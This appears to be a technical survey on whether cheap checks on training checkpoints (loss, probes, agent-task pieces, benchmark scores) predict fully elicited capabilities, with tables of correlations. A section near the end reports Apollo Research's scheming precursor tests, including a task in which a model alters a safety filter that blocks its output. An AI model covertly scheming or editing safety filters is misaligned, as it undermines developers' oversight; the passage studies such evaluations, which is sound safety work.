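For a rho of 0.964 from ten models, z is 2.00 and its standard error is 0.39. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of z runs from 1.24 to 2.76. The reverse formula, ρ = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1), converts this to a rho of 0.84 to 0.99. The table also includes the two values from *No Second Run*, including the one for 13 checkpoints from earlier in training.

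| Sample | Rho | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 base models | 0.964 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| 13 earlier checkpoints of one run | 0.796 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 10 later checkpoints of one run | 0.438 | −0.28 to 0.84 |

The correlation for the ten base models is strong even at the lower end of its interval, 0.84, although a true rho of 0.84 would mean that the check ranks roughly one pair in six wrongly. The rho of 0.438 could come from a good check or a useless one, and ruling out zero with a rho of that size would take about 22 independent checkpoints. The two intervals for checkpoints also overlap so much that the check may not have got worse later in the run.

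All of this assumes independent observations, but checkpoints of one run aren't independent, because each develops from the one before and they share their architecture and most of their training. *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations* (Bland and Altman, 1995) discusses the same problem with repeated measurements of the same patients. If the ten late checkpoints carried as much information as five independent ones, the interval for 0.438 would widen to about −0.74 to 0.96. The ten base models aren't fully independent either, since three belong to Nvidia's Nemotron family and two to DeepSeek's V4. Yu and colleagues give no intervals and treat their correlations as descriptive.

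Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models to compare benchmarks, and researchers still follow this advice. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used fifteen. With fifteen models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. This sample is large enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but too small to distinguish a good check from a slightly better one.

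Estimating sensitivity takes even more data. Catching four crossings out of four is weak evidence that a check is reliable, because a check with a true sensitivity of only 47% would do so about one time in twenty. To rule out a sensitivity below 95% with the same confidence, a developer would need 59 independent crossings without a miss, which is more than any developer is likely to have for a dangerous capability.

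### Questions to ask about a reported correlation

A check's correlation can depend on what it is used to predict, as well as on which models a study used and how many. The check with a rho of 0.964 for SWE-bench Verified scores has a rho of 0.833 for scores on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the same ten models. Both targets are scores after ordinary post-training, and the models could rank differently after full elicitation.

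It also matters whether the researchers chose the check before they saw the results. Yu and colleagues ran the 19 separate measures of APTBench, another benchmark for base models, on their ten models and found values of rho from 0.23 to 0.99. Picking the best of the 19 afterwards would give a rho of 0.99, but part of that would probably be luck. If 19 checks all had a true rho of 0.8 and their errors were independent, the best of them would typically reach about 0.95 on ten models. The real effect is likely to be smaller because errors on the same ten models are partly shared, but a fair test still requires choosing the check first and then trying it on new models.

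*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on capability thresholds when designing an evaluation, so that nobody debates them during the evaluation. A developer should also fix its alarm level in advance, because after testing a set of models, it can nearly always find a level that would have worked on them.

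## Training loss and ordinary benchmark scores as predictors

Developers already track training loss and run ordinary benchmarks throughout training, so they wouldn't need to build special checks if these numbers were enough to decide when to run full elicitation. Loss tracks ability well across models of very different sizes, but it is much less reliable for comparing models of the same size, and it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

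### The case for loss

The training program calculates loss from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the actual tokens of a text:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss L, which is why some researchers call the loss "log-perplexity". A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

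Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more compute C. Researchers describe this with a scaling law such as:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. If α is 0.05, using ten times as much compute reduces the loss above E by about 11%. Developers estimate E, A and α from small training runs, and can then predict a large model's loss before training it. As Zeng and colleagues note, larger models with lower loss generally do better on few-shot benchmarks and after fine-tuning.

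Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues more broadly in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly harness it. If he is right, full elicitation brings out something that loss has already measured. OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. Even if his forecast is correct, a developer wouldn't know from it which dangerous capability to test for.

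The loss of future models is also harder to predict than the formula suggests, because a scaling law fitted to one training method can't predict when developers will find a better one. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

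### What loss leaves out

GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, and the first line falls by about the same amount over its whole length. Most of the models that followed GPT-4, up to early 2026, were therefore probably not much better than it at predicting code, although they could do far more.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on general capability and o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. If a developer had fully elicited GPT-4o's capabilities, found them well below a capability threshold and set an alarm at a slightly lower pretraining loss, the alarm would not have gone off for o3.

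In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Reasoning at length before answering doesn't lower the loss either, according to overfeed.news's report on OpenAI's post. To predict an elicited score from loss, a developer has to estimate separately how much post-training and longer reasoning will add.

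Loss is also an unreliable predictor when measured after post-training. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 small models through every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and found that lower loss on held-out text did not consistently go with better problem-solving after post-training. They attribute this to poor calibration, meaning that a post-trained model's probabilities no longer match how often it is right. Scores from a separate reward model, which rated the written solutions, predicted accuracy better, with correlations between about 0.62 and 0.84 on most tasks. But this check takes more compute than measuring loss because the model has to write out its answers.

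Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. For example, a model that splits a passage into 20 tokens with a loss of 0.9 per token has the same total loss, 18, as a model that splits it into 30 tokens with a loss of 0.6 per token, so the two predict the passage equally well. Measuring loss in bits per byte avoids this distortion if both companies test on the same text. A developer can compare checkpoints from one run without this problem because they all split text the same way.

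### Models of the same size

Much of the evidence that loss predicts results comes from comparing small models with large ones. A developer choosing between versions of one model needs to know whether loss also predicts results when size is constant. Zeng and colleagues continued training a single 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, varying the training objective, the mix of text, the learning rate and how they filtered or labeled documents. They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task. The table gives each check's pairwise error rate; guessing would give 50%.

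| Check before fine-tuning | Commonsense questions | Questions with a retrieved document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next token | 67% | 62% | 65% |
| Perplexity on hidden stretches of text | 30% | 38% | 39% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 43% | 43% | 48% |
| Few-shot score, with a retrieved document | 30% | 23% | 30% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 56% | 55% | 53% |
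| Trained combination of all five | 25% | 27% | 25% |

Ranking models by ordinary perplexity put more than 60% of pairs in the wrong order for every kind of task. The error rate also rose as the true difference between the two models grew, whereas a useful check makes fewer errors when the difference is larger.

The best few-shot score was much more accurate, but a developer could easily have picked an inaccurate one. Asking a model questions to answer from memory before fine-tuning was slightly worse than guessing at predicting how well it would answer such questions afterward, even though this is the obvious check to use. Questions with a retrieved document predicted this far better, but even that result may depend on the design of the experiment. For six of the seven training objectives, the variants with the two highest learning rates scored 42 to 43 on the questions with a retrieved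 document, and the others scored about 35 to 38. Variants with high learning rates also tended to do better after fine-tuning, so much of the check's accuracy may come from separating high rates from low ones.

To test the combination, Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs from 30 of the models and tested it on pairs from the other 20, repeating this with 20 random splits. It still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. It was more useful for making a shortlist. The best model was always among its top seven or eight, so a developer could have fine-tuned fewer than half of the 20 candidates without losing the best one. A shortlist is less helpful for a threshold decision, since several models outside it might also be above the threshold.

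### Why perplexity did worse than guessing

An error rate of 67% means that lower perplexity tended to go with worse results. Zeng and colleagues published individual scores that suggest several reasons for this.

One is the variety of training objectives. Some variants learned to predict the next token, as most language models do. Others were trained by "span corruption", in which the model fills in short hidden stretches of a text from the words on both sides. Ordinary perplexity measures only next-token prediction, so it puts models trained on span corruption at a disadvantage. Yet these models did very well on commonsense questions after fine-tuning. At the highest learning rate, the span-corruption model had a perplexity of about 3.3 and a fine-tuned score of about 75, while the next-token model had a perplexity of about 2.6 and a score of about 71. Each objective was tried at five learning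 rates, so there are 25 ways to pair a span-corruption model with a next-token model. The next-token model has the better perplexity in all 25 pairs, but the span-corruption model scores higher after fine-tuning in 21 of them.

Differences in objective can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity is also misleading among models trained with the same objective. For all seven objectives, the variant with the highest learning rate had worse perplexity but a better commonsense score than the variant with the lowest. A higher learning rate moves the weights further from the variants' shared starting point, which may have worsened next-token prediction while preparing the model better for fine-tuning.

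How well perplexity predicts results also depends on the test text. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on the Pile, which includes a lot of code and academic writing. A model trained only on web pages will predict such text badly, but it doesn't need code to answer commonsense questions. One variant trained only on web pages had a higher perplexity than its counterpart trained on the full mix (2.8 against 2.6), but scored about two points higher on commonsense questions after fine-tuning.

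The 67% is therefore a poor estimate of how often loss would mislead a developer during a normal run, in which the objective stays the same. It does show that developers can't safely use loss to choose between runs with different training recipes. The data mix also changes within many runs, usually at midtraining, and Qi and colleagues found that this can lower ordinary benchmark scores while improving performance after fine-tuning. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, and its average accuracy on six general benchmarks slowly fell. After fine-tuning, however, it solved 19.3% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 6.0% for the same model without the extra training.

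### Unfinished checkpoints

A checkpoint from the middle of a run has another disadvantage, because its learning rate hasn't yet fallen. At a high rate, each training step carries the weights past the values that would give the lowest loss, and they settle only as the steps shrink. Many developers lower the rate along half a cosine wave:

rate at step t = ½ × peak rate × (1 + cos(πt / T))

A quarter of the way through the planned T steps, the learning rate is still 85% of its peak, so a checkpoint saved then has had little of the benefit of learning rate decay.

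Qi and colleagues measured how this affects later scores. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, fully decaying the learning rate in both runs. They compared these models with checkpoints at the same token counts in a run planned for 160 billion. They then gave all four the same fine-tuning on 100,000 examples and tested them on the easiest problems in MATH.

| Model before fine-tuning | General benchmarks | MATH level 1, one attempt | MATH level 1, pass@16 |
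|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run, 20 billion tokens | 46.4% | 2.8% | 17.9% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.1% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| Complete run, 40 billion tokens | 49.4% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.1% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

On the general benchmarks, which the researchers ran before fine-tuning, the checkpoints were about 0.3 points behind, a gap a developer would reasonably ignore. After fine-tuning and 16 attempts, the 40-billion-token checkpoint solved about half as many problems as the complete run. It also did worse than the 20-billion-token checkpoint, although it had scored three points higher on the general benchmarks.

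The single-attempt scores are too low to show much, since the gap at 40 billion tokens is 13 problems solved against 6, out of 437 at level 1. The pass@16 differences are much larger, and the next difficulty level shows the same pattern. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the learning rate and partly to repeated data in complete runs, but their experiment doesn't separate the two.

This error is dangerous in a safety decision because it makes the model look less capable than it is. A developer that fully elicits a mid-run checkpoint may find it below the threshold, when a short extra run with a falling learning rate would have put it above. Both methods that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 reduce the error. The more direct method is to train a copy of the checkpoint further while lowering the learning rate. Averaging neighboring checkpoints takes less compute and cancels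 some of the weights' movement around their best values, but it doesn't teach the model what it would learn from the better data at the end of a run.

### Reading a checkpoint's activations

Another approach uses the checkpoint's activations, the numbers each layer produces when the model processes a question. These may carry information about whether the model can answer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small neural network that takes these activations as input.

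A checkpoint first answered each training question eight times. The probe then learned to predict the share of correct answers from the checkpoint's activations. Once trained, the probe needs only the activations from a new question, so the checkpoint doesn't have to write an answer.

The researchers judged the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a question the checkpoint usually answers correctly than to one it usually gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the probe averaged 0.79 across six benchmarks, while predictions from loss averaged 0.58. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 0.92 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. HumanEval scores are a poor predictor of how well models work as agents.

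A probe also keeps working as the model changes during training. One trained at step 200,000 still scored 0.75 on the last pretraining checkpoint, and results were similar for Apertus, a model from another developer. Once the answers had been collected and the probe trained, testing a checkpoint took about 3 minutes instead of 47. The speedup was much greater for models that reason at length, and one test ran 232 times as fast.

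However, AUROC measures how well the probe sorts questions within one checkpoint. A probe that had only learned which questions are hard could score well even if its predictions didn't rise when the whole model improved. Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. Its real average score fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe's prediction fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, less than a third as much. If the probe understated a sudden gain as badly, it could miss a crossing.

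The probe also predicts a checkpoint's score on a single unaided attempt, so the elicitation gap remains unknown. A developer could in principle train a probe on success rates after full elicitation instead, but would need elicited results on many questions.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Even for finished models, benchmark scores may not reveal how well a model does on longer, messier work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on such tasks, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six, including the two that top the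 index, met the standard.

The index was a better guide to how two models compared. Earlier versions of the same pair, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had index scores of 166 and 164. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that both averaged 65% on the staff tasks. The index correctly predicted that they would perform similarly, but not how far short of the employee standard they would fall.

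An index also averages over different skills, so models with similar totals can have different strengths. Lee broke the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra had a record score of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Their own tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as an employee would.

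The next version showed the same imbalance on a different test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, cybersecurity and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weakness in software engineering. All of these comparisons are between finished models, not checkpoints. But if a model can have a high overall score and still be weak at something as widely tested as software engineering, a developer has little reason to rely on that score to predict a narrow, dangerous skill that few benchmarks measure.

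## Checks built from pieces of agent tasks

Ordinary benchmarks poorly predict how well a base model will work as an agent, and many base models fail at whole agent tasks when run in a scaffold. Several research groups have therefore split agent tasks into pieces that a base model can handle, such as choosing the next edit in a half-finished repair. These checks rank models from different developers well, but they were much less useful to a team choosing between versions of a single model, largely because the versions were so similar.

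### Finding the step that fixes the bug

Yu and colleagues start from a run in which a strong, finished model solved a software task. They replay the run and apply the project's own tests to the code as it stood after different edits. The first edit after which the tests pass is the decisive step, T*:

T* = the smallest T in C for which V(P_T) = 1

C is the set of steps that changed the code, P_T is the combined change up to and including step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

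In an invented example, an agent must fix a website that should lock an account after three failed logins but never does. The agent reads the code in steps 1 and 2. In step 3 it repairs a counter that was resetting after every attempt, but the tests still fail. In steps 4 and 5 it finds that the program locks the account only if "failures > 3", which allows a fourth attempt. It changes this to "failures >= 3" in step 6, and the tests pass. In step 8 it tidies a comment. Steps 3, 6 and 8 changed code, so the decisive step is 6.

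To run the tests fewer times, the program tests the code halfway through the list of edits, discards the half that can't contain the edit that made the tests pass, and repeats. A run with 64 edits needs about seven rounds of tests instead of 64. This assumes that once the tests pass, they keep passing. If an agent fixes a bug, breaks the code again and then repairs it, the search may find the later repair instead of the first fix.

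### Three ways to test a base model at that step

Each check gives the base model the record of everything before the decisive step. In the example, this record covers steps 1 to 5, including the file contents and the failed tests, so the model doesn't have to find its own way to the faulty line.

The likelihood check measures the probability the model assigns to the edit that worked. The score is in bits per byte, and lower is better. Yu and colleagues exclude the tool call's braces and field names from the score, because a base model may assign them low probability without being any worse at programming.

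The edit "failures > 2" would fix the bug equally well, but a model that prefers it gets a worse likelihood score. The opposite error is also possible, since a model may find "failures > 4" almost as likely as the correct edit. The multiple-choice check deals with this second problem. It shows the model the successful edit next to three others that fail the same tests, and records the probability of each answer letter. Models often favor a particular letter, so the tester asks the question four times and moves every option through all four positions:

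score of option o = (p₁(o) + p₂(o) + p₃(o) + p₄(o)) / 4

Here pᵣ(o) is the probability of the letter attached to option o in the r-th ordering. The option with the highest score is the model's answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The ten base models in the study scored between 29% and 51% when allowed to write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

In the third check, the model writes several continuations of its own, each one is run against the tests, and the score is pass@k. This check gives credit for "failures > 2". It also requires the model to issue a working command, which is difficult for base models, so Yu and colleagues supply the command's opening characters. In a small trial, this raised the share of outputs that the scaffold could parse as a command from 27% to 50%.

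### Results for ten models

Yu and colleagues ran the checks on ten base models and compared the results with the scores of the finished models developers had made from those base models. The table shows rank correlations (rho) for checks built from DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks written from scratch, and for four ordinary coding benchmarks. The sampled check uses 32 attempts.

| Check on the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
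|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the decisive edit | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Sampled continuations | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| Multiple choice between edits | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| RepoBench (next line of code, using other files) | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| MBPP (short functions) | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| HumanEval (short functions) | −0.394 | −0.571 |

The base models with higher HumanEval scores tended to become worse agents. Yu and colleagues suggest that scores on such benchmarks are too close together to predict agent performance. MBPP scores range only from 67 to 86, while the finished models' SWE-bench Verified scores range from 39 to 81. This can't be the whole explanation, because RepoBench scores are even closer together, from 73 to 83, and RepoBench was a far better predictor. It may matter more that RepoBench questions, like repairs to a real project,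 require the model to use code from several files.

Using agent records may matter more than finding the decisive step in them. A likelihood check averaged over every step of the same runs had a rho of 0.915, compared with 0.964 for the decisive step, and with ten models the difference could easily be chance. The choice of source tasks made a larger difference to the multiple-choice check, whose rho was 0.90 with questions from SWE-bench Verified but 0.61 with questions from SWE-bench Pro. The likelihood check stayed above 0.9 with all three sources.

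Each developer had used its own post-training, so a base model's rank could have depended on its developer's skill. To control for this, Yu and colleagues gave three base models the same short fine-tuning. Nemotron 3 Nano then solved 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, Nemotron 3 Super 53.1% and Qwen3.5-35B 61.2%. All three checks predicted this order when built from SWE-bench Pro. When built from DeepSWE, the likelihood and multiple-choice checks each put one pair in the wrong order, although the likelihood check had done well on the ten models. With only three models, a random ranking would be entirely correct one time in six.

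### Letting a base model finish the task

A check at the decisive step doesn't test whether a model can explore the project and find the fault. Qin and colleagues designed ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation) to test this too. In ASAP, a base model carries out the whole task by continuing a log, since pretraining taught it to continue text.

The log already contains the first three steps of another model's run, which show the pattern of thought, command and output. The base model writes the next thought and command, the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the log, and this repeats for up to 30 steps. ASAP intervenes only if the model tries to submit its work before editing any file or repeats the same command. The model then gets one short hint, and if it makes the same mistake again, the run ends.

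On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the borrowed steps raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 24% to 33% and MiMo-V2.5's from 28% to 42%. Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because some longer excerpts included parts of the solution. Replacing the excerpts with ones from a different model changed the scores by at most 3 points.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks that each base model solved per attempt. SWE-agent and OpenHands are two scaffolds for the same software tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus tests research over a fixed collection of documents.

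| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |

The models rank similarly under the two scaffolds (rho = 0.89), but their scores depend on the scaffold. Qwen3.5-9B gained 11 points from the switch to OpenHands, and Qwen3-30B lost 3. A developer that set an alarm level with one scaffold would have to set it again after changing to another.

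Four of the models then received the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. Their order on SWE-bench Verified stayed the same, but the gaps between their scores changed. Qwen3-30B rose from 7.4% to 19.6%, while Qwen3.5-9B rose only from 21.9% to 24.6%, so the gap between them shrank from 14.5 points to 5. The weaker base models had more to gain, perhaps because fine-tuning taught them to operate the scaffold.

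Results after developers' own post-training are harder to interpret. In SWE-agent, the finished MiMo-V2.5 solved 74.0% of tasks and the finished Qwen3.5-35B solved 49.4%, although their base models had been less than 4 points apart. Much of this 25-point gap may come from a poor match between the Qwen model and the scaffold, rather than from a difference in potential that ASAP missed. Yu and colleagues list a score of 69.2% for the same finished Qwen model, and in the SWE-agent runs it formally submitted its work only about half the time.

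ASAP has one advantage for safety decisions. If a base model completes a dangerous task in this set-up, the developer has seen the ability directly, at least with three steps of help, and doesn't have to infer it from a probability. Failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because fine-tuning may bring out skills that the base model can't show.

### Questions with flawed answers

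An approach that takes fewer resources is to turn agent runs into a fixed set of questions. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) has 3,727 questions about software work and 2,255 about online research. In some, the model has to write the next command in a run. In others, it has to choose the best plan for installing a program, where the wrong options are the correct plan with steps removed, added or reordered. The benchmark was a response to the weakness of general tests. For example, six models that scored between 86 and 88 on the knowledge test MMLU differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training.

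Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions, mostly by automated review, and judged 727 (43.2%) invalid because the official answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. In one question, two options had the same text but only one counted as correct. They judged 90.5% of the questions on handling installation errors invalid. The auditors were promoting a competing method, but mistakes like the duplicated option don't depend on anyone's judgment.

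The flawed questions still predicted SWE-bench Verified scores. Across the same ten models, the average software score had a rho of 0.879 with SWE-bench Verified, slightly above the 0.867 of Yu and colleagues' own multiple-choice check. Even the installation-error questions reached 0.770. The research questions reached 0.903, so they predicted software repair at least as well as the software questions did. These correlations probably arise because a better base model does better on almost any demanding test, even one with many wrong answers in its key. A check that works for this reason will fail on a model with an unusual profile, such as one with ordinary general ability but heavy training on a single dangerous subject.

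Software has the advantage that tests can establish which edits work. Li and colleagues built a check called RuDE for subjects without such tests, including medical advice, law and finance, and creative writing. One model writes an answer that meets every item on a list of criteria, then a second answer of similar length that breaks a chosen number of them, and another model verifies both. The base model sees the pair as a two-option question:

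score = pairs in which the model favors the better answer / all pairs

The researchers reviewed 100 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic labels on 92. Scores on the easier pairs correlated at more than 0.9 with the finished models' results on the matching benchmarks. Some models did worse than guessing (Qwen2.5-7B favored the better answer in only 41% of pairs), so the correlation may partly reflect how well a base model handles the question format.

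Li and colleagues also trained three base models on medical questions with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-14B finished first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B last, as RuDE had predicted. A developer going by size would have expected Qwen2.5-7B to beat Qwen3-4B. Li and colleagues still consider a good RuDE score necessary but not sufficient, because a model may recognize a good answer without being able to write one.

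### Versions of a single model

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports much less encouraging results. Researchers at Nvidia were developing a midtraining stage for software agents and needed to choose the data and settings. They tracked four checks on the base model, including Yu and colleagues' likelihood check on DeepSWE runs. All four improved with midtraining, but the team found that they didn't follow post-training results closely enough to guide its decisions, so it relied on short fine-tuning runs instead. Several people worked on both papers.

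A narrower range of scores in the midtraining experiment could explain the difference. Yu and colleagues' finished models ranged over 42 points on SWE-bench Verified. The midtraining team's main experiment compared five versions of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with between 0 and 500 billion tokens of midtraining. After identical fine-tuning, they scored from 60.7 to 64.5, and the four versions with any midtraining were within a point of one another. On a larger Nemotron model, repeating the same evaluation changed the score by about a point, so there may have been no real differences among those four to predict.

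A standard formula gives the correlation to expect in a narrower group:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the Pearson correlation in the wide group, and u is the standard deviation of the outcome in the narrow group divided by that in the wide group. The likelihood check had an r of 0.965. The standard deviations of the finished models' scores are about 1.6 points for the Lightning versions and 13.4 for the ten models, so u is about 0.12 and r′ about 0.40. Five versions are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.40 from zero. The formula assumes that the check is equally noisy in both groups. It may be less noisy for versions of one model, which share a developer and a post-training recipe, so the true correlation could be higher.

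Comparing the ten models in pairs tests the checks more directly. In seven of the 45 pairs, the finished models are less than 3 points apart, and in the other 38 they are more than 5 points apart. The multiple-choice check from DeepSWE ranks three of the seven close pairs in the wrong order, which is about as good as guessing, but only three of the other 38. The sampled check gets two of the close pairs wrong and none of the other 38, though it ties two of them. So even on Yu and colleagues' own data, these two checks are unreliable for differences as small as those the midtraining team cared about, such as the 3 points gained on SWE-bench Verified by adding agent records to the training mix.

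Restricted range therefore explains most of the conflict over ranking, but not why a large improvement in a check can come with a small improvement in the agent. In Yu and colleagues' controlled comparison, the likelihood score fell from 0.149 bits per byte for the weakest model to 0.092 for the strongest, while the fine-tuned score rose by 32.7 points, or almost 6 points for each drop of 0.01. Midtraining on 500 billion tokens lowered Lightning's likelihood score from 0.171 to 0.140 but raised its fine-tuned score by only 3.8 points, or a little over 1 point for each drop of 0.01. At the first rate, Lightning would have gained about 18 points. The comparison is rough because the two sets of likelihood scores come from different source tasks, but the discrepancy is large.

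One possible reason is that a tenth of the midtraining data consisted of records of agents at work. Training on such records makes the text of any agent run easier to predict, including parts that have little to do with solving the problem. Another of the team's checks, LoCoDiff, was even easier to influence. In it, a model must produce the final version of a file from the history of its changes. Lightning got none right before midtraining and 26.8% right after 500 billion tokens. In a separate test, a version trained on just 10 billion tokens, half of them records of code changes, got 29.8% right. When a check score jumps after a change of data, developers should therefore find out whether the new data resembles the check.

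Scores on different target benchmarks can also move in opposite directions. For the larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, 280 billion tokens of midtraining raised the fine-tuned score on DeepSWE from 11.7 to 15.7 and lowered it on SWE-bench Pro from 53.9 to 51.8. The researchers don't regard the fall as a consistent effect, because it didn't appear after shorter fine-tuning. If the fall is real, no single check score could correctly rank the versions before and after midtraining for both benchmarks.

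### Early tests for scheming

All the results so far concern useful skills. The closest evidence for a dangerous one, scheming, is Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for such behavior, built tests of two abilities that it thought a scheming model would need. One was reasoning about itself. In one task, the model must notice that a safety filter blocks a word it has to put in an email, and change the filter. The other was keeping track of what other people know, for example by ordering party supplies without revealing a baby's sex to the user.

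In December 2024, Apollo Research published tests of scheming, and it later ran both these and the early tests on 22 models, 100 times per test. It then looked for pairs of thresholds that would have let the early tests work as an alarm. A miss was a model that scored below the early-test threshold but above the scheming threshold. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that avoiding misses was almost trivial. Apollo judged the miss rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions. The early tests failed even though both sets used the same finished models, so there was no need to predict the effects of post-training.

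The 22 models differed enough for their scores on the early tests to correlate at 0.816 with an index of general ability, so a narrow range of models isn't a good explanation here. The scheming scores correlated with that index at only 0.412, probably because they depend on a model's willingness to scheme as well as its ability. Badly chosen difficulty also contributed. The easy versions of the early tests were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were useless or misleading. Without a hint, even very capable models often failed to notice that a filter was changing their words, and many models scored zero. Models could have become able to scheme before a developer saw any success on the hard versions.

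Apollo Research recommends testing the dangerous ability itself wherever possible, rather than an ability that is supposed to develop before it. Yu and colleagues' method fits this advice fairly closely, since its questions come from the kind of task on which the developer wants to predict performance. But the method needs an automatic test of success and a record of a successful attempt. Yu and colleagues got their records from models much stronger than the base models they tested. A leading developer that wants to know whether its new model will be the first to cross a capability threshold has no stronger model to supply these records, so human experts would have to complete the dangerous task and record every step.

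## Repeated sampling and short fine-tuning as predictors

A developer that has no record of a successful attempt can still sample a checkpoint many times and look for rare successes, if it can grade the answers. It can also fine-tune the checkpoint briefly and test the result. Both checks are closer to full elicitation than measuring likelihood is. In experiments on math, coding and tool use, they detected potential that single-attempt scores missed. They are less reliable as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

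### Rare successes

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. A benchmark that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, just as it would for a model that never solves the problem. For reinforcement learning, the two models are very different. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments below, the model writes a group of answers to each training question, and a program gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

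advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the question. With groups of 32, a model that is right 1% of the time produces at least one right answer in about 28% of groups, compared with about 0.3% for a model that is right 0.01% of the time.

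A model's coverage is the probability it gives to good answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage in the base model is necessary and sufficient for the success of both post-training and best-of-N sampling, in which a user generates N answers and keeps the best one. One reason loss can predict these results poorly, according to the paper, is that a model can acquire good coverage from less training data than it needs to bring its loss close to the optimum, especially on long texts.

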